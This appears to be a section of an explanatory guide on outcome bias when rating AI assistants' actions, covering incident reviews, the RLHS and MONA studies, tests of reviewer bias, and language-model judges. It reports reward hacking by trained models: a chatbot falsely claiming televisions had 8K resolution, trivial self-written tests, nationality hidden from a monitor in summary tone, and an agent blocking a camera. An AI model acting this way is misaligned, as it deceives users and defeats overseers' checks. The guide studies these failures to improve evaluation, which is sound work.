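The third failure is estimating the odds in hindsight. A reviewer who knows that the connection failed may remember the tight transfer time and forget how often travellers make the connection. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding text that triggers biases in news readers, lists signs of hindsight bias, such as the phrase "they should have known" and citing early warnings while ignoring how uncertain things looked at the time. It does not count a retrospective as biased if it includes the earlier uncertainty. Whoever edits an incident report can look for the same signs and ask the writer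 what else the assistant could see that night.

Evidence from before the result is an even better source for the odds. The assistant may have recorded an estimate when it acted, though the reviewer should check it. The team can also count the good and bad outcomes of similar actions up to that date. If a reviewer who knows the result puts the risk at one in three and a colleague who doesn't puts it at one in twenty, that gap is a reason to recheck the record before anyone grades the decision.

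### Ratings before or after the result

Developers who train assistants on people's ratings face the same choice on a larger scale. They can ask for a rating as soon as the assistant acts or wait to see what happens. Two papers from January 2025 recommend different approaches.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself shapes that prediction. A model can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic about the outcome.

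The researchers tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to learn about three options from a chatbot that can see all their features. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had it, the value was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

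When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the true value to customers fell below zero. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Liang and colleagues then trained it on ratings given after a simulated result showed the customer whether the product met the requirement. With this training, both the ratings and the true value rose.

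They also had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots and rate it twice, before and after learning whether the product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

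Before the result, people could hardly tell the two apart. But the chatbot could see whether the television had 8K resolution, or that the shop didn't list it, and the customer could not, so the result in this experiment was not luck. In Baron and Hershey's terms, it revealed Actor Information, which made it fair evidence about the chatbot. A user with a complete log learns no such information from the missed connection in Case A.

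In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend judging each step without its later results. They want to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take early steps only to raise its later score. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), each step earns credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. The overseer doesn't see what the step led to.

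In the first of three experiments, a model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored high even though its code was poor. Training with MONA led to a lower measured score but better code.

In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then make the loan decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the monitor did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did not convey nationality this way.

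In the third experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera with one of the blocks and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues then went back to the loan task and made the approval depend on results. After each summary, they had a fixed version of the model finish the task and used the score of its decision as the approval. The model began to hide nationality in its summaries again.

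A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. They acknowledge that it also doesn't prevent the shopping chatbot's trick, since a single persuasive message can still win the overseer's approval. They describe Liang and colleagues' method as a remedy for that kind of single-step reward hacking, but argue that for future systems far more capable than people it will be safer to keep judging by foresight and deal with persuasion in other ways.

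So the two experiments address different problems. Which one an unrequested action resembles depends mainly on what the rater can see and whether the assistant can influence the result the rater sees.

Users who have only the assistant's own message to go on should wait to rate an action until they have seen its result. An assistant that announces "I found you a better flight" can get an immediate thumbs up for a misleading description, and the user will discover the truth only on the trip. The wait has to be long enough for a failure to show, which could take months for deleted folders.

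If a reviewer has an independent log and can estimate the odds, they should rate the action before looking at the result, as in the six steps. This matters most when the result depends mostly on chance, or when the possible loss is large but rare, because most results will then be good. It also matters when the assistant reports on its own success, since training on those reports could teach it to produce reassuring ones. The block experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple version of that problem.

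Simulation can reduce the effect of luck on ratings. A rater who sees one simulated night of Case A still has a 5% chance of seeing the missed connection and may mark the assistant down for it. But Liang and colleagues define the value they want to measure as an average over possible outcomes. If a developer simulates many nights and averages the hours saved or lost, the result approaches +2.35 hours, provided the simulator's odds are right.

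Where practical, a developer can also collect both ratings. Over many actions, falls from the first rating to the second can reveal misleading descriptions, though a single fall doesn't show that the action was wrong. If the assistant tells users that a connection fails 5% of the time and the rating falls after about 5% of trips, users were properly informed. If it falls after 30% of trips, the assistant has probably been understating the risk.

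### Measuring the reviewers

A team can test its own reviewers for outcome bias by running a small version of the bypass experiment. Every reviewer gets the same practice log, such as the one from Case A, with the odds, the stakes and all other relevant information included. A coin toss decides whether a reviewer's copy ends with a caught or a missed connection. Each reviewer then rates the quality of the decision. Because the copies differ only in the ending, any difference in the average ratings beyond chance is outcome bias.

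Smaller effects take more reviewers to detect. With n reviewers in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average ratings has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs n = 2 × 2.8² / d², or roughly 16 / d², reviewers.

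To detect an effect of d = 0.77, which Aiyer and colleagues found when the patient made the decision, the team needs 27 reviewers per group. For d = 0.3, it needs 178. Thumbs ratings require more reviewers because they record less information. If 70% of reviewers would press thumbs up after a success and 50% after a failure, the team needs about 96 per group.

Few review teams are that large. A test with ten reviewers per group can reliably detect only a d of about 1.3 or more, so finding no difference would mean little. A team of five can do better if each person rates 20 different practice logs, with a separate coin toss for every log. If the 100 ratings were independent, they could detect a d of about 0.57. One person's ratings are not fully independent, so the real figure will differ somewhat, but comparing each reviewer's own ratings removes the effect of some people being stricter than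 others. No reviewer should see the same log with both endings, because many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Reviewers may also take more care when they know they are being tested, so they can agree in advance that practice logs will sometimes appear in their normal queue, but not be told which ones. A third group that isn't told the outcome would show how reviewers grade the same log without it, and whether the bias raises grades after success or lowers them after failure.

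Practice results should not be used to correct individual verdicts, since an average shift is a poor guide to how any one reviewer will judge on a given day. They are useful for deciding whether blind review is worth doing, and for checking later whether it helped.

### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models to judge assistants' behaviour because there are too many logs for people to read. The evidence on whether these judges show outcome bias is thin and mixed. The models that Toubia and colleagues set up to imitate survey participants showed no significant effect of the outcome in the bypass case. But Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility. In that study, language models showed much larger effects than people did. The first study was about imitating particular people and the second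 was about hindsight, so neither settles how a model that knows the odds would grade an assistant's decision.

Model judges have a related weakness. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) catalogues their biases, including "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would approve of Case B on the nights when it goes well.

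Sometimes the judge doesn't receive the evidence it needs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk where an agent has to check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. Language models judged 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each faulty run made by putting a single error into a correct one. In one kind of faulty run, the agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility. The customer gets the same money and the same reply as in a correct run, much as a reckless action that happens to turn out well looks the same to the user as a sound one.

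One model with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For the four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, so it was not detecting the errors. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs.

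It was much worse at checking the reply to the customer. Some faulty runs ended with an invented promise, which Mohammadi worded in four different ways. The model flagged one wording every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model flagged all the correct runs and 99% of the faulty ones. Mohammadi tested only two models, both far weaker than the leading systems, and planted the errors himself, so the exact rates won't apply to other judges. Comparing each faulty run with a correct twin is still useful for any judge, because its score on faulty runs can't be interpreted without knowing how often it flags correct ones.

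Hiding the outcome from a model is easier than hiding it from a colleague. The developer can end the log at the action and start a fresh session with no notes from earlier reviews. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well models evaluate agents, the judge similarly sees the information the agent had at each step and what it then did, but nothing from later steps.

A fresh session also makes outcome bias easier to measure in a model than in people. The developer can give the model the same log twice, once with each ending, and it won't remember its first answer. Ratings can vary between identical runs, so the developer should repeat each version several times and compare the gap between the endings with that variation. The logs should include forbidden actions and bad bets as well as sound ones, because a judge that rates everything highly would show no gap but would still be useless.
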